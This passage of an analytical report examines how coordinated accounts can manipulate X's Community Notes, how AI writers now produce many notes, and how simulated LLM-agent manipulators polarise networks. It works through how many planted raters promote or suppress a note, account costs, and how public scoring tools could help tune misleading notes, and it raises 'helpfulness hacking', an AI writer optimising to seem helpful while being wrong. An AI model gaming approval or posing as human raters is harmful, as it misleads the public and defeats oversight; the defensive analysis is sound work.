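A few very active contributors already have a large effect on which notes appear. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters had supplied about 80% of the ratings. They then reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. Removing ten of them caused 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes (3%) to lose their "helpful" status, and another 7,768 notes were no longer labelled "not helpful".

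The most active tenth of raters were more sharply divided by party than less active raters, and leaned towards defending Republican posts. Nudo and colleagues inferred this from ratings of notes on posts by known Republicans and Democrats, so the finding describes how people rated notes and may not match how they would vote.

This study shows how much influence an operator could gain by taking over or buying a few long-established accounts, but it isn't evidence of an attack. The ten raters may have been careful volunteers, in which case ignoring their ratings removed genuine support from the notes they approved. The researchers also let the algorithm reconsider old notes, whereas X fixes a note's status after two weeks, so fewer notes would change on the live platform.

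### Manufacturing agreement

To promote a note, an attacker needs accounts that the algorithm places on both sides. Note A in the earlier example scored 0.2, with the support of all ten raters at +1 and none of the ten at −1. Suppose ten planted supporters are at −1, among the ten real opponents, and all rate the note as 1. The average rating at −1 rises from 0 to 0.5, so the two equations become

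0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1

0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.5

Adding them gives 0.6 + 2iₙ = 1.5, so the helpfulness score iₙ is 0.45 and the note appears, even though none of the real opponents has changed their mind. Seven planted accounts would have been enough to make it appear.

Selvam and colleagues used X's data from January 2025 to test how well this would work on real notes. For each note less than two weeks old, they calculated the fewest extra ratings that would lift it over the threshold. They did this once for the range of viewpoint scores that their simulated accounts had obtained, and once for the full range found among real raters. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten extra ratings could promote.

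| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Range obtained in simulation | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure of "up to 10.7%" refers to notes that scored below the median and already had at least ten ratings. It assumes that the attacker's accounts could have any viewpoint score found among real raters. The figure is 7.0% when the accounts' scores are limited to the range the study showed to be obtainable.

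Both figures measure changes in the algorithm's score, not the accuracy of the notes. Some low-scoring notes are accurate but divisive, and others have too few ratings. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were very hard to promote, and notes with many ratings also tended to be harder to promote than those with few. A campaign would therefore have more success with a slanted note that some people already liked than with an obvious fabrication.

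The analysis covers only the core algorithm, not the other checks X runs, and X deployed a further defence before the study came out. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, and a fifth had interned there. They therefore knew the system in detail but also had an interest in reporting that X had dealt with the problem. Outsiders can check the attack itself because the code and ratings are public.

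Suppression probably lasts longer than promotion. The extra ratings that follow publication can quickly remove a bad note, but a note that has gone back to waiting for ratings gets less attention. Laprevotte found that 44.3% of older pending notes with good but too few ratings received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. These notes hadn't necessarily been attacked, but they show that raters can easily overlook pending notes, which only raters can see.

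A persuasion campaign may only need to suppress a note for a few hours, since a note that regains its status the next day will have missed much of the audience.

### Detecting accounts that rate together

X looks for accounts whose ratings match too closely to be a coincidence. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them and see how much the score changes. Repeated attacks are vulnerable to this because an operator who uses the same ten accounts on fifty notes gives all ten the same fifty notes in their rating histories. Using different accounts each time would make the pattern less obvious, so detection can force an operator to use more accounts even when it doesn't catch all of them.

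Coordinated raters are hard to identify by similarity because honest raters also resemble one another. If two people each rate 100 notes chosen at random from 10,000, they will have one note in common on average. If both choose from the same 500 notes about a few politicians, they will have 20 in common. Nudo and colleagues found that real raters return to the same authors. Very active raters typically covered about 430 different authors, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random. A strict detector might therefore discard the ratings of enthusiastic partisans who are not coordinating.

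X has extended the check to look for coordination between the people who write notes and those who rate them. According to X's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, the algorithm "prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". This wording describes protection against coordinated promotion of a note, but doesn't make clear whether X would also ignore ratings from a group that rated an accurate note down.

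Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes from one side as a sign of suppression. This drop was easy to see in their simulation of coordinated raters. But the algorithm was sometimes poor at inferring which side a note belonged to, so a platform would need another way to classify notes. A drop could also mean that one side had started writing worse notes.

### Asking people at random

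Many raters choose which notes to rate, so an attacker can focus on a particular note. X therefore also asks a random sample of contributors to rate particular notes. Selvam and colleagues developed a defence in which the algorithm calculates a second score from these requested ratings and doesn't publish the note if the two scores differ too much.

Asking only a sample of accounts to rate each note could make promotion much more expensive. Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten accounts would cost an operator $30 a month for phone numbers, plus 50 cents for the time to cast ten votes. If X asked only 1% of accounts to rate a given note, an operator who needed ten of the sampled ratings would need about 1,000 accounts, and the phone numbers would cost $3,000 a month.

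Random sampling seems the most promising of X's defences because it doesn't require anyone to decide who is honest, and people can still rate whatever they like. However, each note needs enough sampled ratings. Laprevotte examined two sets of roughly 11,500 unpublished notes that different rules would have published. Only 5.5% of the notes in one set and 28.8% in the other had at least three sampled ratings. With so few ratings, a difference between the scores could easily be due to chance.

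The sampling check, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, can only stop a note from appearing, so it can't rescue an accurate note that a group has rated down. A platform could in principle use sampled ratings to restore such notes, but there are so few of these ratings that it would probably restore some bad notes as well.

### Stricter rules and longer delays

Raising the publication threshold would make promotion harder but suppression easier. At the worked example's threshold of 0.40, an attacker needs seven planted accounts to publish note A and six to remove note B. At 0.50, the attacker would need 16 accounts to publish note A but only two to remove note B. X already uses 0.50 for notes that attract many complaints about problems such as missing sources.

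Laprevotte's proposed replacement for the threshold has the opposite effect, making notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. It would publish a note once its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X had already published. The note would still have to pass this test if one more person gave it the harshest possible rating. Used alongside the existing algorithm, the rule cut the share of notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%.

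Laprevotte then tried a version in which a note also had to pass with one supportive rating removed. Five accounts could now promote 11.9% of pending notes, but this version added only 19,927 notes to those X had published, compared with 35,945 without this requirement. Most of the speed advantage also disappeared.

X also delays every successful note for a short time so that more people can rate it, and for longer if a model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. In March 2025 X changed this model so that it could delay up to 60% of the notes that eventually settle as helpful, instead of 25%. The delay gives honest raters time to outvote a group promoting a bad note, but it also gives a misleading post more time to spread without a correction.

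### Limiting active raters

As another check, X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, which would be about 1,300 people in the data Nudo and colleagues used. If the score falls too far, the note needs more ratings. This makes it harder for an operator to publish many notes with the same few accounts.

A strict limit on active raters would restrict the volunteers who do most of the work. It would delay many good notes, since ignoring ten people was enough to change the status of thousands of notes. It would also do little against an operator with many accounts that each rate only occasionally.

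X separately requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint axis, so one or two unusual supporters are not enough for a note to pass. But an attacker who already has accounts on both sides may meet this requirement without extra effort.

### Checking that raters are different people

False agreement depends on one operator posing as several people, so the most direct defence is to verify that each account belongs to a different person. X already requires a verified phone number and a six-month-old account, which makes each account more expensive, but one person can buy several phone numbers.

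Stricter checks would cost attackers more but, as Selvam and colleagues point out, would also exclude legitimate contributors. People without identity documents might be unable to take part, and people who correct a government's claims might not want to give a platform their real names. Losing them could make the raters less varied, which would weaken a system that depends on agreement between different groups.

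Identity checks also wouldn't stop real people from coordinating. Shadow of Ezra's subscribers could each have a genuine account, and the five accounts in the UK case may have belonged to five different people. A platform would still need to detect coordination or rely on a random sample of raters.

Little is known about how well these defences work in practice. Neither X's announcement nor the paper by Selvam and colleagues gives figures for how many attacks the defences stop or how many honest ratings they discard. X could test the defences by hiring people to attack a private copy of the system, then publish the results.

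### Whether AI makes false raters cheaper

In the cost estimate by Selvam and colleagues, phone numbers account for nearly all of the $30.50, so using AI to automate the votes would save at most 50 cents. AI also can't shorten the six months it takes for a new account to become old enough.

This estimate doesn't include the work of building a believable record for each account. If an account needs 200 ordinary ratings before it is useful, at five cents each, that adds $10 of labour per account, or $100 for ten accounts. An AI system that did this work for almost nothing would cut the total from $130.50 to about $30. For the 1,000 accounts an operator might need to get past random sampling, it would save about $10,000. AI could therefore matter most against defences that force an operator to maintain many accounts.

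The group behind the data-centre posts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, which is some indirect evidence that operators want this kind of help. But its accounts were for posting rather than rating notes. Neither Indicator nor CJR reported that AI ran any of the accounts that rated notes down.

X's rules let approved AI contributors write notes but allow only people to rate them, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. Selvam and colleagues add that no Community Notes platform offers a public interface for software to submit ratings. These restrictions control the AI systems that X knows about, but they offer much less protection against an AI agent that poses as a person on an ordinary account.

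## AI-written notes as a test of cheap volume

An AI persuasion campaign can produce misleading posts far faster than volunteers can correct them. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes for Community Notes, a working bridging system on X, although X still allows only people to rate them. The number of notes published each day has nearly doubled since then. Because notes now take very little effort to write but still need human approval, raters' time limits the system more than writers' time does.

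### How X admits AI writers

Anyone whose X account has a verified email address and phone number can apply to run an AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on Community Notes, describe the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. X first checks the writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. A second model, ClaimOpinion, predicts from the text whether raters will find a note helpful, and X does not admit writers with too many low scores. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started this process and 32 had submitted notes to raters.

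An approved AI writer gets a list of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a claim is true. It can submit notes, delete them and follow their ratings. Raters can see that AI wrote the notes.

A new writer may submit 10 notes a day. After that, its quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

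A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. This gives writers a reason to avoid divisive subjects. A writer whose hit rate matched the publication rate for notes on scams (about 27%) could submit 500 notes a day, compared with only 31 at the rate for notes on elections (7.4%). Actual quotas would differ because X excludes many notes with fewer than ten ratings from the calculation, but the incentive would be the same.

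Before there were any AI notes, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a paper written partly by X staff, argued for keeping human raters because people trust notes based on who evaluates them, not who drafts them. If AI also did the rating, whoever controlled the models would decide which corrections appeared.

### X became the main author

CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported in November 2025 that eight bots were contributing about 10% of notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes from 24 active AI writers between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* instead measures AI's share of published notes, which are the ones ordinary users can see. It found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of these in the first three weeks of May 2026.

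X ran most of the large accounts that wrote AI notes. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts using X's system, the Community Writer, produced more than 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all notes rated helpful. Indicator had described the people behind the accounts as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", and X's ownership became clear only when its engineers published their paper and code.

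According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer uses the same interface as outside writers and has to meet the same quotas. But X doesn't have to pay for Grok or for access to posts on X, which notes often cite. DiResta points out that outsiders do. People still decide which notes appear, but X now writes most of the ones they approve.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. They report that the daily number of published notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. For every 100 notes published daily at the start, there were 186 at the end. X's six accounts wrote about 102 of those 186, leaving at most 84 for everyone else, so other writers' published notes have probably fallen by about 16%. AI may not have caused this fall, because the number of people writing notes was already declining in 2025, according to Indicator. Still, some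 AI notes have probably replaced notes that people would have written.

### AI and human notes compared

Three studies give publication rates for both kinds of note, and they don't agree on which does better.

| Notes compared | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| One AI writer and people, on the same set of posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

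The first row comes from the R Street Institute, the second from *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026), and the third from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

Among notes that received a verdict, R Street Institute found that raters judged 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Dividing the publication rates by these figures gives the share of notes that received a verdict, about 20% for AI and 13% for humans. More of AI's advantage therefore came from receiving a verdict than from being rated helpful once it did. The choice of posts may explain this, since AI writers work from a list of posts that users have already questioned.

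Deleting notes can also raise a writer's apparent publication rate. The Community Writer withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after three ratings. If a writer submits 100 notes, deletes 40 and gets 9 published, its publication rate is 9% with the deleted notes included and 15% without them. DiResta puts the rate for X's accounts at about 9% with deleted notes included, similar to other leading AI writers and lower than some of the most prolific human writers.

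Li and Bakker offer the fairest comparison, although they were testing their own AI writer. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post. Where a post had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18.

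This small advantage varied with raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

AI's advantage in speed depends on access to posts. Writers with a good record can use X's largest list, where a tenth of posts appear within nine minutes. The Community Writer has this access, and it submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer. But writing notes faster doesn't make people rate them faster. In R Street Institute's data, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes.

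AI and human writers also cover different posts. Among posts with a published note in June 2026, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. The AI writer in the study by Li and Bakker had its largest advantage over people on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and little or no advantage on AI-generated images and video. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, while people cited Reuters in 1.6% of theirs and were far more likely to cite posts on X. Raters who criticised the AI writer's notes were also more likely than critics of human notes to call them unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

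DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that breaking political rumours are harder for AI. DiResta's bot looks for requests about US elections, and several models choose posts, draft notes and check one another's work before DiResta approves each submission. Many local government websites block automated visitors, and an official may explain an incident only on Facebook or X, so the bot has to wait for a journalist to publish the same facts elsewhere. An accurate, neutral note can still fail to get enough support from raters. AI writers wrote some of the failed notes on the Los Angeles election rumour.

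### Ten ratings for every note

A note generally needs at least ten ratings to be published. Suppose raters submit 10,000 ratings a day and writers propose 1,000 notes, so each note gets ten ratings on average. If AI adds another 1,000 notes and people rate no more than before, the average drops to five. The extra notes could then reduce the number that get published, unless raters concentrate on some notes and ignore others.

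X has avoided this outcome so far by limiting what reaches raters. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, and others reject weak drafts. In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted roughly 40,000, of which about 3,600 became visible to ordinary users. According to Miller and colleagues, it accounted for 52% of published notes but used 22% of ratings. All other writers therefore needed nearly four times as many ratings per published note. R Street Institute found a similar gap in its earlier data, with 304 ratings per published AI note and 908 per published human note.

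Using fewer ratings does not always help readers, because a writer can also do this by avoiding posts where hundreds of raters weigh in without reaching agreement. Those are often the posts a political campaign cares about. DiResta reports that the share of notes still waiting for more ratings has barely changed in three years.

The filters can miss campaigns that spread a claim thinly across many posts. The Community Writer skips many posts that are unlikely to attract ten raters, and posts on even the largest list account for only 8.1% of views on X. If a campaign published 1,000 versions of a claim and 500 people saw each one, the claim would get 500,000 views, but no single post would be an attractive target for a note. AI can write the 1,000 corrections, but publishing them would require about 10,000 ratings from people.

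X's other experiment with AI writing uses even more of raters' time. In February 2026 it introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using people's suggestions. De and colleagues found that revision made the notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8% were published. The median collaborative note had five ratings, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each revision counts as a new note, and only 41% of people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. Some contributors may also dislike the idea, since about 5% of suggestions were objections to using AI at all.

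### Publishing by precedent

If ratings are scarce, a platform could try to publish more notes with the ratings it already has. This is the main purpose of the rule that Laprevotte proposed in November 2026, which judges a note against five that X has already published. X's current algorithm treats a lack of ratings much like a lack of approval, because its penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note:

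helpfulness score ≈ average approval × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and average approval is the average amount by which they exceed what the algorithm predicts from each rater's leniency and viewpoint. A note with an average approval of 0.5 scores 0.26 after 10 ratings and needs 36 to reach the threshold of 0.40. It can get there without any rater changing their mind, as long as later raters agree with the earlier ones.

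The eight measures in Laprevotte's rule are the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings and the number of raters with strong views, each measured separately on the two sides of the viewpoint axis. Strength on one side can't make up for weakness on the other. A new note with support of 4 on the left and 3 on the right can beat an earlier note with 3 on each side, but not one with 2 on the left and 5 on the right. A note also fails if any note that X has rated "not helpful" had ratings at least as strong on every measure.

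In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule published 105,019, compared with X's 91,670. It missed 22,596 of the notes X published, but using both methods would have increased the number published by 39%. When both published the same note, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, after allowing for X's delays. The notes that only the rule published had a median of 50 ratings, slightly below the 57 for X's own, so the rule mostly adds notes that already have a fair number of ratings.

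People X had randomly asked to rate notes rated the additional notes "helpful" 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for X's published notes. Some of the additional notes also depended on favourable early ratings. Of those the rule accepted before their final status was due, 34% would no longer have passed by then. X could remove these notes by checking again, but many people would already have read them.

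Besides making it easier for false raters to promote notes, a live version could treat each newly published note as a precedent, and under this rule an extra precedent can only make publication easier. A campaign that got five weakly supported notes published might then lower the standard for every later note with a similar pattern of ratings. The replay avoided this weakness by using a fixed list of precedents.

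### Writing for approval

The Community Writer is optimised to write notes that raters will find helpful. One of its two writing models had extra training on notes that people had found helpful. The system takes up to three drafts from each model, and ClaimOpinion picks the best. Li and colleagues had warned that this kind of optimisation could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong.

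A rising publication rate wouldn't reveal this problem. Suppose a model writes 80 accurate notes and 20 inaccurate ones, and raters approve 10% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones. Eight accurate notes and one inaccurate note are published. The model then learns a style so convincing that raters approve 30% of both kinds, so 24 accurate notes and six inaccurate ones are published. The publication rate has risen from 9% to 30%, but the share of published notes that are inaccurate has also risen, from 11% to 20%.

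There is little direct evidence on whether this is happening. In a 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite, Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers. In Li and Bakker's study, 24.0% of critical ratings on AI notes called the note incorrect, compared with 22.6% on human notes, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI notes also cited somewhat more reliable sources. But the "incorrect" labels are raters' opinions, and raters would not label a note incorrect if it had deceived them. Li and Bakker's AI writer also had no special training on ratings, so their results can't show what such training does. Miller and colleagues report the Community Writer's approval, speed and reach, but no independent check of its accuracy.

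An operator could use the same methods to write misleading notes. ClaimOpinion and the Community Writer's code are public, so anybody can test drafts before submitting them. Established AI writers can also see their notes' ratings in real time, broken down by raters on each side and those in between, which is almost ideal feedback for learning what both camps will accept. To get this feedback, a writer needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones in the previous 90 days. That would take a human fraudster a lot of legitimate work, but it is feasible for an AI system.

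A false note can spread even if raters never approve it. In October 2025 a proposed note falsely claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved it, but CJR reports that screenshots circulated and became the basis for a tweet by Senator Ted Cruz. The rating process can't withdraw screenshots of a note, whether a person or an AI system drafted it.

### Labelled writers and hidden accounts

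X can manage the volume of AI notes because it knows which accounts are AI writers. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten notes that reached a verdict, X cuts that writer's quota to two notes a day. A hidden campaign can post from thousands of accounts without such a quota and replace any that perform badly. Raters also know they are there to judge a note, while someone scrolling through a feed may like a post without considering whether it is true. The success of X's filters is therefore much better evidence that a platform can manage declared AI contributors than that it can stop covert ones.

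Disclosure has limits even inside Community Notes. Indicator found that the programme's most active contributor was an automated account tied to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity company that said it was trying to warn people about cryptocurrency scams. Like every contributor, the account had a pseudonym assigned by X. The official AI label would have shown raters that software wrote the notes, but not who ran the software or why. X's own six accounts carried that label for months before outsiders learned that they belonged to X.

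## Simulated networks under coordinated attack

X can monitor its declared AI writers, but it can't launch a covert AI campaign against its own users to see which defences work. So researchers attack simulated networks instead. Schroeder and colleagues argue that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how AI swarms behave, because defenders can't inspect a real swarm's decisions.

The most relevant study found that several defences reduce the damage from an attack but generally don't undo it. None of these defences ranks posts by approval across opposing groups, and no published study appears to have tested a bridging feed against coordinated accounts.

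### Six manipulators among simulated users

In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) had a language model play every user of a social network. They used Twitter and Reddit networks from Chitra and Musco's work, along with artificial ones. Each simulated user, or agent, has an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of stubbornness and a level of activity.

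At each step, the program picks one agent at random, favouring the more active ones. The model writes a post of one to three sentences expressing that agent's opinion, and the post goes to everyone the agent can influence. The model then generates a new opinion for each recipient in response to the post.

The attacker controls two, four or six accounts and moves each to the extreme it already leans towards. "Persistent" manipulators never change their opinions and have the highest possible activity level. "Susceptible" manipulators get a smaller boost in activity and can still be persuaded.

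Polarisation, averaged over ten runs, rose faster and further with more manipulators. Persistent manipulators did much more damage than susceptible ones, and networks with susceptible manipulators often drifted back towards normal. The most effective strategy was to spread the accounts across communities on both sides of the argument and pick well-connected users in each. The pattern was similar with three language models, although the size of the effect varied.

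This attacker tries to divide the network, using accounts that push each side further in the direction it already leans, so the average opinion need not change. The researchers measured the spread of opinions and their average distance from neutral, which shows whether a few accounts can divide a network. A campaign to convert everyone to one view would need a different test.

### Defences that reduce the damage

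The researchers tried five general defences that don't require anyone to identify the manipulators.

| Defence | What changes |
|---|---|
| Wider feeds | Agents also see randomly chosen earlier posts from across the network |
| Extra ties | Each agent starts receiving posts from some randomly chosen strangers |
| Neutral content | Agents also see balanced posts from an outside source |
| Filtering | Agents ignore half of the posts from anyone whose opinion is beyond 0.5 in either direction |
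| More activity | All agents post more often |

All five defences reduced the effect of the attack, but polarisation generally stayed above its level in a network with no manipulators. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues graph these comparisons without stating the size of the effects, so it is hard to say how much of the damage each defence prevented.

Getting ordinary users to post more had a notable effect because it stopped the manipulators from dominating the conversation. If six manipulators have an activity level of 1 and 94 ordinary users have a level of 0.1, the manipulators write 6 / (6 + 9.4) = 39% of the posts. If the platform raises the ordinary users' level to 0.4, the manipulators' share falls to 14%. But this only works if the attacker can't add accounts. With 40 manipulators and the ordinary users still at 0.4, the manipulators' share rises above 50%.

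The researchers also recruited some agents as moderators. Neutral moderators always posted balanced messages, while contrarian moderators argued against whatever most of their neighbours believed. Contrarians generally worked better during an attack, but without one they could increase polarisation by introducing extreme views. A platform would therefore need to know it was under attack before using contrarian moderators.

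The wider feed is the defence most like a ranking change, but it picks posts at random. The agents never like or rate posts, so the simulation produces no approval data for a bridging algorithm to use. The manipulators also never adapt. A real operator could keep its accounts' stated opinions just inside the filter's limit, although milder posts might persuade fewer people.

### Bridging feeds without an attacker

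Two simulations tested bridging feeds, but neither included an adversary. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) created 500 agents from real respondents' answers to a US election survey. The agents shared news stories and reacted to one another's posts for about one simulated day. The study compared three feeds, the third of which ranked posts by how many likes they received from the party opposed to the author's.

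| Feed | Toxicity | Comments that crossed party lines | Likes that crossed party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular posts from accounts the agent follows | 0.09 | 6% | 2% |
| Most popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Posts with the most likes from the opposing party | 0.07 | 67% | 41% |

The percentages are converted from an index of interactions between and within parties. The bridging feed produced far more contact between the parties and the least toxic conversation. However, Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that their agents never worked out how the algorithm ranked posts and never tailored their posts to it.

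An attacker could exploit this rule without faking any likes. Suppose 60 of 100 Democrats and none of 100 Republicans like a post that attacks Republicans. The post has no likes from the opposing party if its author is a Democrat, but it has 60 if it comes from an account posing as a disillusioned Republican, and it may then go to the top of the feed. The max-min rule, which scores a post by its approval rate in the less approving party, would give it zero in both cases.

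Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated 500 agents who could choose whom to follow. They tested six changes to the simulated platform, including a form of bridging based on wording, in which the feed favoured posts with empathy and reasoning. With this feed, the share of follows that crossed party lines rose from about 8% to 13%, the largest improvement of the six. But results varied between runs, and one of the five runs without any change also reached 13%.

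The bridging feed also weakened the link between having extreme views and attracting attention. However, it slightly increased inequality in visibility, because a small set of high-scoring posts got much of it. A campaign that learned to write such posts could benefit from this concentration.

### Attacks on other ranking systems

In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) tested coordinated accounts without a bridging feed. They simulated recommendations of news, films and music to 200 agents, and measured what share of the recommendations shown to ordinary users were for items the coordinated accounts were promoting. They compared each attack with a matching run without an attack.

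When the system recommended items at random, the attack made almost no difference. When it favoured popular items or used a mixture of popularity and personal taste, the promoted items' share rose by 14 to 47 percentage points on the film and music data. A system that learns from the network of who likes what was harder to manipulate. Fake profiles had essentially no effect at injection rates of up to 15%, and at 25% they raised the share by about 3.5 points.

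The ranking rule can thus greatly affect what an attacker gains, which is encouraging for bridging in principle. But a bridging rule changes the attacker's task. Attacks on ordinary recommender systems usually promote a particular item, whereas Selvam and colleagues point out that an attacker's natural aim in Community Notes is to build accounts that can fake agreement on many notes. The attacks on Community Notes remain the most direct tests of bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn listed as an open question which bridging signals best resist manipulation, and none of these simulations compares those signals.

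### Attackers and defenders in mathematical models

Earlier researchers studied attacks with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people express a mixture of their inner opinion and their neighbours' opinions. In *Network disruption*, Chen and Rácz (2020) let an attacker take over k accounts and change their inner opinions, which range from 0 to 1. They proved that the attacker does best by moving those opinions to the extremes, and that polarisation can rise by no more than 3k.

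On a Twitter network of 548 people, an attacker who took control of 20 accounts raised polarisation from 0.29 to 2.34. Opinions spread out less than this eightfold increase suggests, as their standard deviation rose only from 0.023 to 0.065. The attacker knew everyone's opinions and connections. A simpler method, turning people with average opinions into extremists, was often nearly as effective.

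An attacker can increase polarisation more by pushing people towards opposite extremes than by pushing in one direction. Suppose two linked people both have an opinion of 0.5. Moving one person's inner opinion to 0 raises polarisation from 0 to 1/72. Also moving the other person's to 1 raises it to 1/18, four times as much, and returns the average opinion to 0.5.

A campaign that wants to persuade people would push all its accounts in the same direction. In this model, the average expressed opinion equals the average inner opinion, so a campaign that controls 20 of the 548 accounts can move the average expressed opinion by at most 20/548, or 0.036, wherever those accounts are in the network.

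Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, gave the attacker more freedom. Everyone starts with the same opinion, and the attacker can change all the inner opinions within a total budget. If the attacker wants to maximise the sum of polarisation and disagreement between neighbours, the network's structure limits the result through a single number, λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian:

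worst result = B / (1 + λ₂)

Here B is the attacker's budget, the largest allowed sum of squared changes in inner opinion. The value of λ₂ is zero if the network consists of separate parts, and it tends to be low if only a few links join two large parts.

With four people and a budget of 4, two separate pairs have a λ₂ of 0 and a worst result of 4. Joining the pairs with one link raises λ₂ to 0.59 and lowers the worst result to 2.52. Adding a second link, completing a ring, raises λ₂ to 2 and lowers the worst result to 1.33. Rácz and Rigobon showed that choosing links to protect against this kind of attacker is closely related to maximising λ₂, which is why one of their methods looks for bottlenecks.

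These extra links protect a network only against an attacker who wants division, not against one who moves all four people to the same opinion.

Gaitonde and colleagues also considered a defender who makes some people harder to influence, for example by teaching them to recognise fake accounts. They found an efficient way to calculate whom to protect for many of the attacker's possible goals. This is closer to what is needed to defend against persuasion, although the calculation doesn't show whether such lessons work.

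They then let people form opinions through one network and argue in another, as when someone reads strangers' posts and later quarrels with colleagues. This separation usually makes the attacker more powerful, though there are exceptions. A platform that measures disagreement only between its own users could therefore miss much of the damage.

### Moving opinion while polarisation falls

The earlier four-person network shows how a campaign can make a network look healthier. The four people are linked in a chain in numerical order. Persons 1 and 2 have an inner opinion of 1, and persons 3 and 4 have an inner opinion of −1.

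Now add an account that always expresses an opinion of 1 and never listens to anyone. If it connects to person 1, that person's expressed opinion becomes

z₁ = (1 + z₂ + 1) / 3

where the first 1 is person 1's inner opinion and the second comes from the new account. The other equations stay the same. If the account connects to person 4 instead, the extra 1 goes into the equation for z₄. The table gives the results for the four real people, leaving out the campaign's accounts.

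| Campaign | Average opinion | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.39 |
| One account connected to person 1 | 0.04 | 1.56 |
| One account connected to person 4 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Two accounts connected to person 4 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Person 1 already agrees with the account, so connecting to person 1 achieves little. Person 4 disagrees and has only one other contact. The account moves person 4 from −0.71 to −0.06, and person 3 follows part of the way, from −0.43 to −0.18. Polarisation falls by more than half because the campaign pulls one camp towards the other. A platform that used polarisation to judge its network's health would count this as a success.

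The link between the two camps does not reliably protect against persuasion either. It slightly reduces how far an account connected to person 4 moves the average, from 0.30 to 0.26. But it also gives an account connected to person 1 a route into the opposing camp, which moves the average by 0.04. Without the link, that account could not move the average at all.

### When people need confirmation

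In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a second account saying the same thing adds less than the first. The first moves the average from 0 to 0.26, and the second moves it to 0.38. People may respond differently, dismissing a rumour from one contact but believing it after hearing it from a second who seems unconnected to the first. Sociologists call this pattern complex contagion.

It makes redundant pathways more valuable to a campaign. If each of n independent routes reaches a person with probability p, the chance that at least two do so is

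P₂ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The table uses p = 0.3, as in the Facebook example.

| Routes | Chance of hearing the message at least once | Chance of hearing it from at least two routes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

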